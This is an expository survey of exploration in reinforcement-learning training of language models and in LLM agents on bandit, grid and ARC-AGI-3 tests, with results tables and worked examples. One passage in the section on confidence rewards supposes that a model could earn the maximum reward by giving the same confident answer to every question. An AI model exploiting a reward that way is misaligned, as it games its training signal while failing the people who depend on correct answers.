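Between steps 500 and 750, while entropy was falling gently, the agent's accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of factual questions and by 5.6 on another. Each set had only about 36 questions, so the agent gained about three correct answers on the first and two on the second. With samples of 500 questions, the step 750 scores were 35.0% instead of 41.7% and 55.6% instead of 66.7%. Two larger evaluations of version 5 also gave different overall averages, 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't resolved the conflict, but version 5 ranked first in both.

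### Rising entropy and failed runs

Entropy can also explode without a bonus for it. For example, lowering the probability of a likely token moves probability to the alternatives. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied four combinations of model and dataset, using Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They chose training settings that would make the reward collapse, meaning it fell by more than half within 50 updates and stayed low. Each time, entropy rose sharply as the reward fell.

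They then estimated how each token's update would change entropy and removed the updates that would raise it most. All four runs stayed stable for the length of the experiment. When they also removed the updates that would lower entropy most, the reward collapsed even earlier than with no filter. For Gemma on a set of mathematics problems, it collapsed after about 250 updates, compared with 500 without a filter. Stability therefore depended on which updates they removed.

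A remedy for one of the two failures can worsen the other. Clip-Cov removes some of the updates that lower entropy, and in these runs removing such updates hastened the collapse. YSS and colleagues chose settings that fail, so their results don't show how often rewards collapse in ordinary training. Their filter also doesn't address the separate problem of entropy that is too low.

One of Yu and colleagues' runs shows how hard it can be for a failed model to recover. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, between steps 3,600 and 4,000. (Their results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600.) Answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95% to 1%. Because nearly every answer was wrong, most groups had identical marks and provided no signal for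 recovery. This was a single run, and it doesn't show that Clip-Cov caused the failure.

### When low entropy is productive

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, running each combination once. Entropy didn't predict which method would be most accurate. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 71.0%, almost the same as the 71.8% it reached with GRPO. Verma also reports useful learning at low entropy in some runs with another model.

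The connection between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Entropy*, while a model trained only on mathematics, their rank correlation was −0.89 on programming problems, meaning that lower entropy went with better scores, and 0.63 on a test of following instructions.

Yu and colleagues explain such results by splitting the entropy of complete answers into three parts:

H(Y) = H(R) + p · H(Y | right) + (1 − p) · H(Y | wrong)

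Here Y is the answer, p is the probability that it is right, and H(R) is the uncertainty about whether it will be right. Suppose a model is right half the time, with four equally likely right answers and 16 equally likely wrong ones, counting different derivations as different answers. Its entropy is 0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.77. Training might make the model always right while keeping all four right answers equally likely, which would lower the entropy to 1.39. Different training might leave it right half the time, but with only one right answer and four equally likely wrong ones. The entropy would again be 1.39, but this model would make as many errors as before and would mainly have lost variety.

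In practice, training removed both errors and some variety. Yu and colleagues grouped correct answers by solution strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is lower when a few strategies dominate. After training, this number was between 84% and nearly 100% of its original value. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 94.8% of the MATH500 problems at least once in 64 attempts. It solved 93.0% after training with GRPO and 89.6% after training with GTPO. GTPO's low entropy did little harm when the model gave a single answer, but more when it had many attempts.

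### Confidence as the only reward

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* that rewarding a model for low entropy can increase its accuracy, so low entropy does not always hold a model back. Their method, RENT, gives the model no information about which answers are right. The only reward is the negative of the average entropy of its token choices, so the model gets a higher reward for answers it writes with confidence.

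The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 11.0 |
| Reward for the required format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 15.6 |
| Random rewards | 91.0 | 77.4 | 15.6 |
| Reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers | 93.3 | 82.2 | 17.2 |
| Reward for confidence (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 27.0 |

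Better formatting explains only part of the gain on the harder problems. However, every benchmark except GSM8K used the same questions for training and testing. The models had no access to the solutions, but they could adapt to those particular questions. On GSM8K, where the test questions were new, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models.

Rewarding a model for confidence can improve its accuracy if its most common answers are often right. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On another question, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 100% on the first question and falls to zero on the second. Its average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but the reward can't correct the error on the second question. A model could also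 earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question with complete confidence, like the surprise-avoiding agent that stands still in a maze. Prabhudesai and colleagues didn't see this happen, and in the runs they plotted, accuracy rose along with confidence.

### Overconfidence and what the model still knows

Confidence works as a reward only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Revisiting Entropy* found that training can weaken this difference. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to the tokens in its correct answers than to those in its incorrect ones. Training with GRPO raised both sets of probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a less reliable sign of whether it was right.

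Both this miscalibration and entropy collapse got worse when the researchers penalized entropy and eased when they rewarded it. The link between the two therefore held when the researchers changed entropy deliberately, although they tested this on only one model.

A language model's policy can narrow while its knowledge of the world continues to change. The greedy learner never updates its estimate for the slot machine it neglects, but GRPO keeps no estimate of how well each method works and adjusts the policy directly. The model's knowledge is stored in the same weights as its policy, so an update can change what it knows even about topics outside the batch. A search agent with a narrow policy can also still read a new document and use it in its answer.

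Training narrows the range of methods the model tries, and therefore the range it can be rewarded for. A method's probability never reaches exactly zero, but if it is 0.001, only about 0.8% of groups of eight answers will include that method. In a training run of ordinary length, the model has effectively abandoned it. The results with 64 attempts show that a model can still do much of what it could do before training if it samples often enough. They don't measure whether a trained agent investigates unfamiliar surroundings.

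### Bonuses for uncertain steps and rare answers

A designer can reward exploration at particular points instead of raising entropy everywhere. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work. The paper adds a capped entropy term to the advantage of each token. Training treats this term as a constant, so the term reinforces choices made at uncertain points without directly rewarding the model for becoming less certain.

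A bonus for rare final answers instead applies the idea behind the UCB rule to whole answers. Suppose the bonus is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of times the model has given that answer to the question. If the model has answered "12" 100 times and "18" once, the bonus is 0.05 for "12" and 0.5 for "18". If a group then contains seven answers of "12" and one of "18", all wrong, the model would learn nothing from it without the bonus. The bonus gives "18" a positive advantage and "12" a negative one, so the model shifts away from the error it keeps repeating.

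Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives the rare wrong answer, "18", an advantage of 2.65, the same as a right answer gets among seven wrong ones. A smaller bonus wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. The designer has to add the bonus after the division or leave the division out. Without the division, "18" gets an advantage of 0.39, compared with 0.875 for a single right answer.

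Such a bonus suits questions with few possible answers. In a multiple-choice test, it fades once the model has tried every option. If any number can be an answer, the model can keep earning the bonus by guessing new numbers, much as a curious agent earns reward from static. The bonus also doesn't encourage new methods that lead to a familiar answer.

### Rolling back after a collapse

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene only after entropy collapses. They trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and inspects images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. An early choice can determine the rest of a search, so a small loss of variety in individual steps can greatly reduce the variety of complete searches.

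The method compares moving averages of entropy and answer quality, so falling entropy alone doesn't trigger it. If entropy drops sharply while quality stays flat over several checks in a row, the method restores the model and the optimiser (the program that applies the updates) to their state before the collapse. Training then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus, weighted at 0.005, and a learning rate reduced from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

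Tai and colleagues demonstrated this by resuming one run from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent scored higher on validation questions than it did when the original run continued from that step. By step 25 it answered 42.3% correctly. The researchers changed the bonus and the learning rate together, and a restart also produces new random samples, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped or how reliably the method works.

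The method also discards all training after the restored checkpoint. After the first five steps, generating the answers for each step took about 25 minutes on average, so earlier detection would save a lot of time. In some of Verma's other runs with the search agent, the number of turns per question jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. That would be a useful warning in a run of several hundred steps, but Tai and colleagues' whole run lasted only 25 steps.

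## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Training can narrow what a language model tries, but that alone doesn't show how the trained model behaves when it lacks information. Researchers test this by placing models in unfamiliar environments and recording their actions. The weights usually stay fixed during such a test, so a model can learn about its surroundings only from its context, the text it receives before each action.

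### Slot machines written out as text

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem described in words. The basic prompt listed five buttons and the result of every earlier press, and the model chose which button to press next. One button paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The researchers varied five features of the prompt to produce 32 designs. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

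In five of ten runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half. The greedy rule failed this way in 48% of runs and UCB in 2%. When the researchers extended the test to 500 rounds, GPT-4 had abandoned the best button by the end of more than 60% of its runs. The rewards from the shorter runs did not reveal the problem. GPT-4's median reward over 100 rounds was higher than UCB's, because a run that settles on the best button early by chance loses no reward to trying the others.

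Making the model pick its words more randomly, by raising its temperature from 0 to 1, reduced the failures only from five runs in ten to four. Asking GPT-4 for a probability for each button prevented these failures but caused another, in which it kept pressing all five buttons about equally often.

The only design that worked included a hint to explore, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of each button's average and number of presses in place of the list of results. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in about 3% of runs with this summary and 12% with the raw list. The summary contains no information that isn't in the list, so part of the difficulty was keeping track of the evidence.

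Agents committed early in newer tests too. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds choosing which of two other agents to give work to. In most of the 30 runs, they settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs they had picked the worse one. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), a model searching for the highest point of a hidden landscape often found a minor peak and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby. Simple programs that explored first and exploited later did better.

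### Knowing the right choice and not making it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on similar problems. Given ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 2-billion-parameter model tried four buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 2.5. The models rarely tried a new button after about the first ten rounds.

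The smallest model also tended to copy its own history. When the context repeated one button many times, it chose that button again 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest model did so 14% of the time.

The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's score and act on the result. The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time. When it did, it chose that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% (64% in the paper's introduction) it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

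Making the models try every button once at the start improved results more than any other method the researchers tested. The largest model then performed almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently use the information from those first tries.

Fine-tuning on reward also helped. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on the buttons' rewards, with a penalty of 5 for an answer that named no valid button. The smallest model's coverage of the buttons fell at first but had risen by 12% after 30,000 updates. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button raised coverage from 50% to 70%. An agent can't keep collecting this bonus instead of doing the task, because it can earn the bonus at most ten times in a run with ten buttons. Training on 32,000 recorded runs of UCB also worked, with regret close to UCB's.

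*Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that training an agent on task rewards can make it explore less. The paper measures coverage, the share of an environment's checkpoints that an agent finds when it has no task. Qwen3-4B's average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after training with GRPO to complete tasks.

The difference may come from which behavior each reward encouraged. In the bandit, a model that overlooks a good button loses reward in the same run, so training on reward also encourages exploration. In a household task with a stated goal, walking straight to the right cupboard earns as much reward as searching the whole house. Entropy collapse could also contribute. The two papers used different models and environments, so comparing their results doesn't show which explanation is right.

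### Measuring errors from actions alone

An agent may fail because it didn't find the information it needed or because it didn't use it. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, test exploration and exploitation in separate bandit tasks. They find reasoning models most promising for exploitation, though often too slow or expensive. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, distinguish exploration errors from exploitation errors within a single run, using only the agent's moves.

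Their agent moves through a hidden grid one cell at a time. It sees its position, the directions open to it and any task in its current cell. It wins by completing a final task, the goal. Some tasks need all their prerequisites and others need only one. The tasks form a directed acyclic graph, which means that no task can depend on itself through a chain of others. They have random names, such as D7UX, so that the model can't guess their order.

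A task is pending if the agent knows where it is and has completed its prerequisites but not the task itself. Which moves are useful depends on what is pending:

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wrong move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is pending | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Exploration error |
| The goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are pending and no unvisited cells remain | The pending tasks | Exploitation error |
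| Other tasks are pending and unvisited cells remain | Both kinds | Both errors |

Entering an unvisited cell or completing a pending task is progress and never an error. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. This rule alone is too lenient, because an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations is always getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore compute a score for the moves since the last progress:

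S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of connections between cells that the agent has used, minus the number of cells it has visited, plus 1, so it rises when the agent closes a loop. The agent may use each connection twice and visit each cell twice without a penalty, which lets it look into a dead end and come back. The terms e and n count any further uses and visits. If there are several useful destinations, a move that raises S is an error.

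Suppose five cells lie in a row, and the agent has just made progress in cell 2. It then walks to cells 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The table compares two situations. In one, nothing is pending and cells 1 and 5 are unvisited. In the other, the goal is pending in cell 5.

| Move | S | Nothing pending | Goal pending in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0 | No error | No error |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | No error | No error |
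| 4 to 3 | 0 | No error | Exploitation error |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | No error | Exploitation error |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | Exploration error | No error |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | Exploration error | No error |

If nothing is pending, every move brings the agent closer to cell 1 or cell 5, so the problem can be detected only through S. The fifth move uses the connection between cells 2 and 3 for the third time and visits cell 3 for the third time, which raises S by 2. If the goal is pending, turning away from it counts as an error immediately, and the later moves towards it do not. The error rate is 2/6 in both cases.

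Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They tried each set of instructions in 27 runs on nine types of map, allowing up to three moves per open cell. Across the models, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 95% of the variation in success rates, while that of the exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. This partly reflects the design of the task, since an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found.

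Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 100%. In the second half of a run, Claude tended to head straight for its target, while Gemini kept visiting new cells along the way.

As in the bandit tests, better records helped. Park and colleagues added a program that, before each move, listed the visited cells, the reachable unvisited cells and the pending tasks. All of this followed from what the model had already seen.

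| Model | Success rate | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 with the summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with the summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |

Giving the tasks meaningful names had mixed effects. When they were named after steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, but the model made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. Each figure comes from only 20 runs.

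The measure can't show why an agent moved, because it counts a lucky step into a new cell the same as a step the agent chose in order to learn something.

### Games without instructions

In Park's grids, the model knows from the start that it has to reach a goal by completing prerequisites. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which nobody tells the agent how to win or what the controls do. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

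An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs to complete each level, compared with a human baseline. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline as the median number of actions among people who completed the level. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

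Frontier models scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from those two models. They usually identified what an action did but failed to work out the rule behind it. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout.

In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but it could still complete the first level by acting on this theory, and did so in 37 actions. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. It had kept its theory through the first level because nothing it did there produced evidence against it, which is the same reason an agent keeps choosing a decoy in a bandit problem.

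GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. It often mentioned the right idea but went on considering others and didn't turn it into a plan.

Some of the failures came from the harness, the program that passes observations to the model and the model's actions to the game. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn, much as a bandit learner with a short window has to keep re-testing arms. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

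ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. The scores in the table are from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
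| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Claude's July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports November's standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without stating the setup, so that score presumably comes from an adapted setup.

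Memory made a large difference even for the strongest models. With no reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the adapted one. Astra's best run also cost less in the adapted setup, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard one.

### What the scores leave open

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. To do this, it almost certainly had to discover the rules in few trials, so the general claim that language models can't explore is out of date. But the score counts the actions used to learn a game together with those used to win it, so an agent that explores inefficiently and then plays flawlessly may get the same score as one that explores well and plays carelessly.

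The games are also easier to explore than many real environments. They are deterministic, so an agent doesn't have to repeat an action to find out whether a result was luck. Some have an undo button, which lets the agent reverse mistakes. Nothing changes while the agent is thinking, and every level has a fixed way to win.

Practice on similar games may have helped too. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate so many similar puzzles for training that a model hardly needs to adapt to new ones, and suggests that this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. For example, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour numbering although the prompt didn't mention it. A model can't memorise test games that are kept private, but it may still have practised on similar ones.

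Language-model agents still struggled with noise in October 2026. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed budget of noisy measurements to find the best candidate in simulated laboratory tests. A high reading could come from a good candidate or from chance, so the models had to divide the budget between trying new candidates and re-testing promising ones. Three models spent most of the budget on re-testing. On artificial data, one model made the opposite mistake and trusted single readings, and every model made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy.

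Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing and led two of them to make much better choices on real protein data. Karim and Keon's agents had no tools and no memory beyond the history in the prompt, so the results don't show how the same models would do in a better harness.

### Is varied sampling curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. When the weights are fixed, raising the temperature, generating many answers or retrieving documents changes the language model's input or how it picks words, but doesn't update a model of the environment.

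They set four conditions for calling an agent curious. It must predict how the environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly for what it can learn from them, and retain what it has learned after the observations have left its context. For open-ended curiosity, it must also choose its own questions.

Suppose an agent studying a new material has two theories about it. One experiment would give the same result under both theories, and another would give different results. A curious agent would run the second. An agent that merely generates varied ideas might run either, and adding the result to its context wouldn't make its next choice more deliberate.

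The bandit results support the distinction between variety and exploration, since neither a higher temperature nor a request for probabilities made GPT-4 explore well.

Fixed weights are weaker evidence. The UCB formula is also fixed, but a UCB learner still learns by updating its averages and counts. A language model's context can play the same role. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning from context can meet their first two conditions, but argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent act in order to learn. They also argue that the improvement is lost once the context is gone.

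GPT-6 Astra's results weaken the point about retention. It kept notes on the rules, positions and unfinished plans of each game in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test with programming tools, it built models of the games, and for one maze it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. This comes close to meeting the first two conditions, and saved notes and programs can outlast the context. ARC Prize notes that such results reflect the model and its tools together.

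It is harder to establish whether Astra acts in order to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test in which an agent chooses between actions of similar value to the task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when researchers switch off its internal reward for learning. But an ordinary language model has no separate reward for learning to switch off, and neither does an agent that follows the Gittins index. Such an agent tries uncertain arms only because the information may bring more reward later, so an agent can explore well without being curious in this sense.

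Their own framework also supports a more cautious conclusion than their main claim. For systems whose workings can't be inspected, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. ARC-AGI-3's published scores count only actions, but the benchmark could provide some of the missing evidence if researchers also recorded a model's predictions before each action. The games have exact rules, so the predictions would be easy to check.

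Amayuelas and colleagues also discuss systems with an explicit incentive to learn. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation and favours actions whose results the hypotheses predict badly. A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment, and searches for large changes in belief. It can choose which questions to pursue, but only within datasets that people supply.
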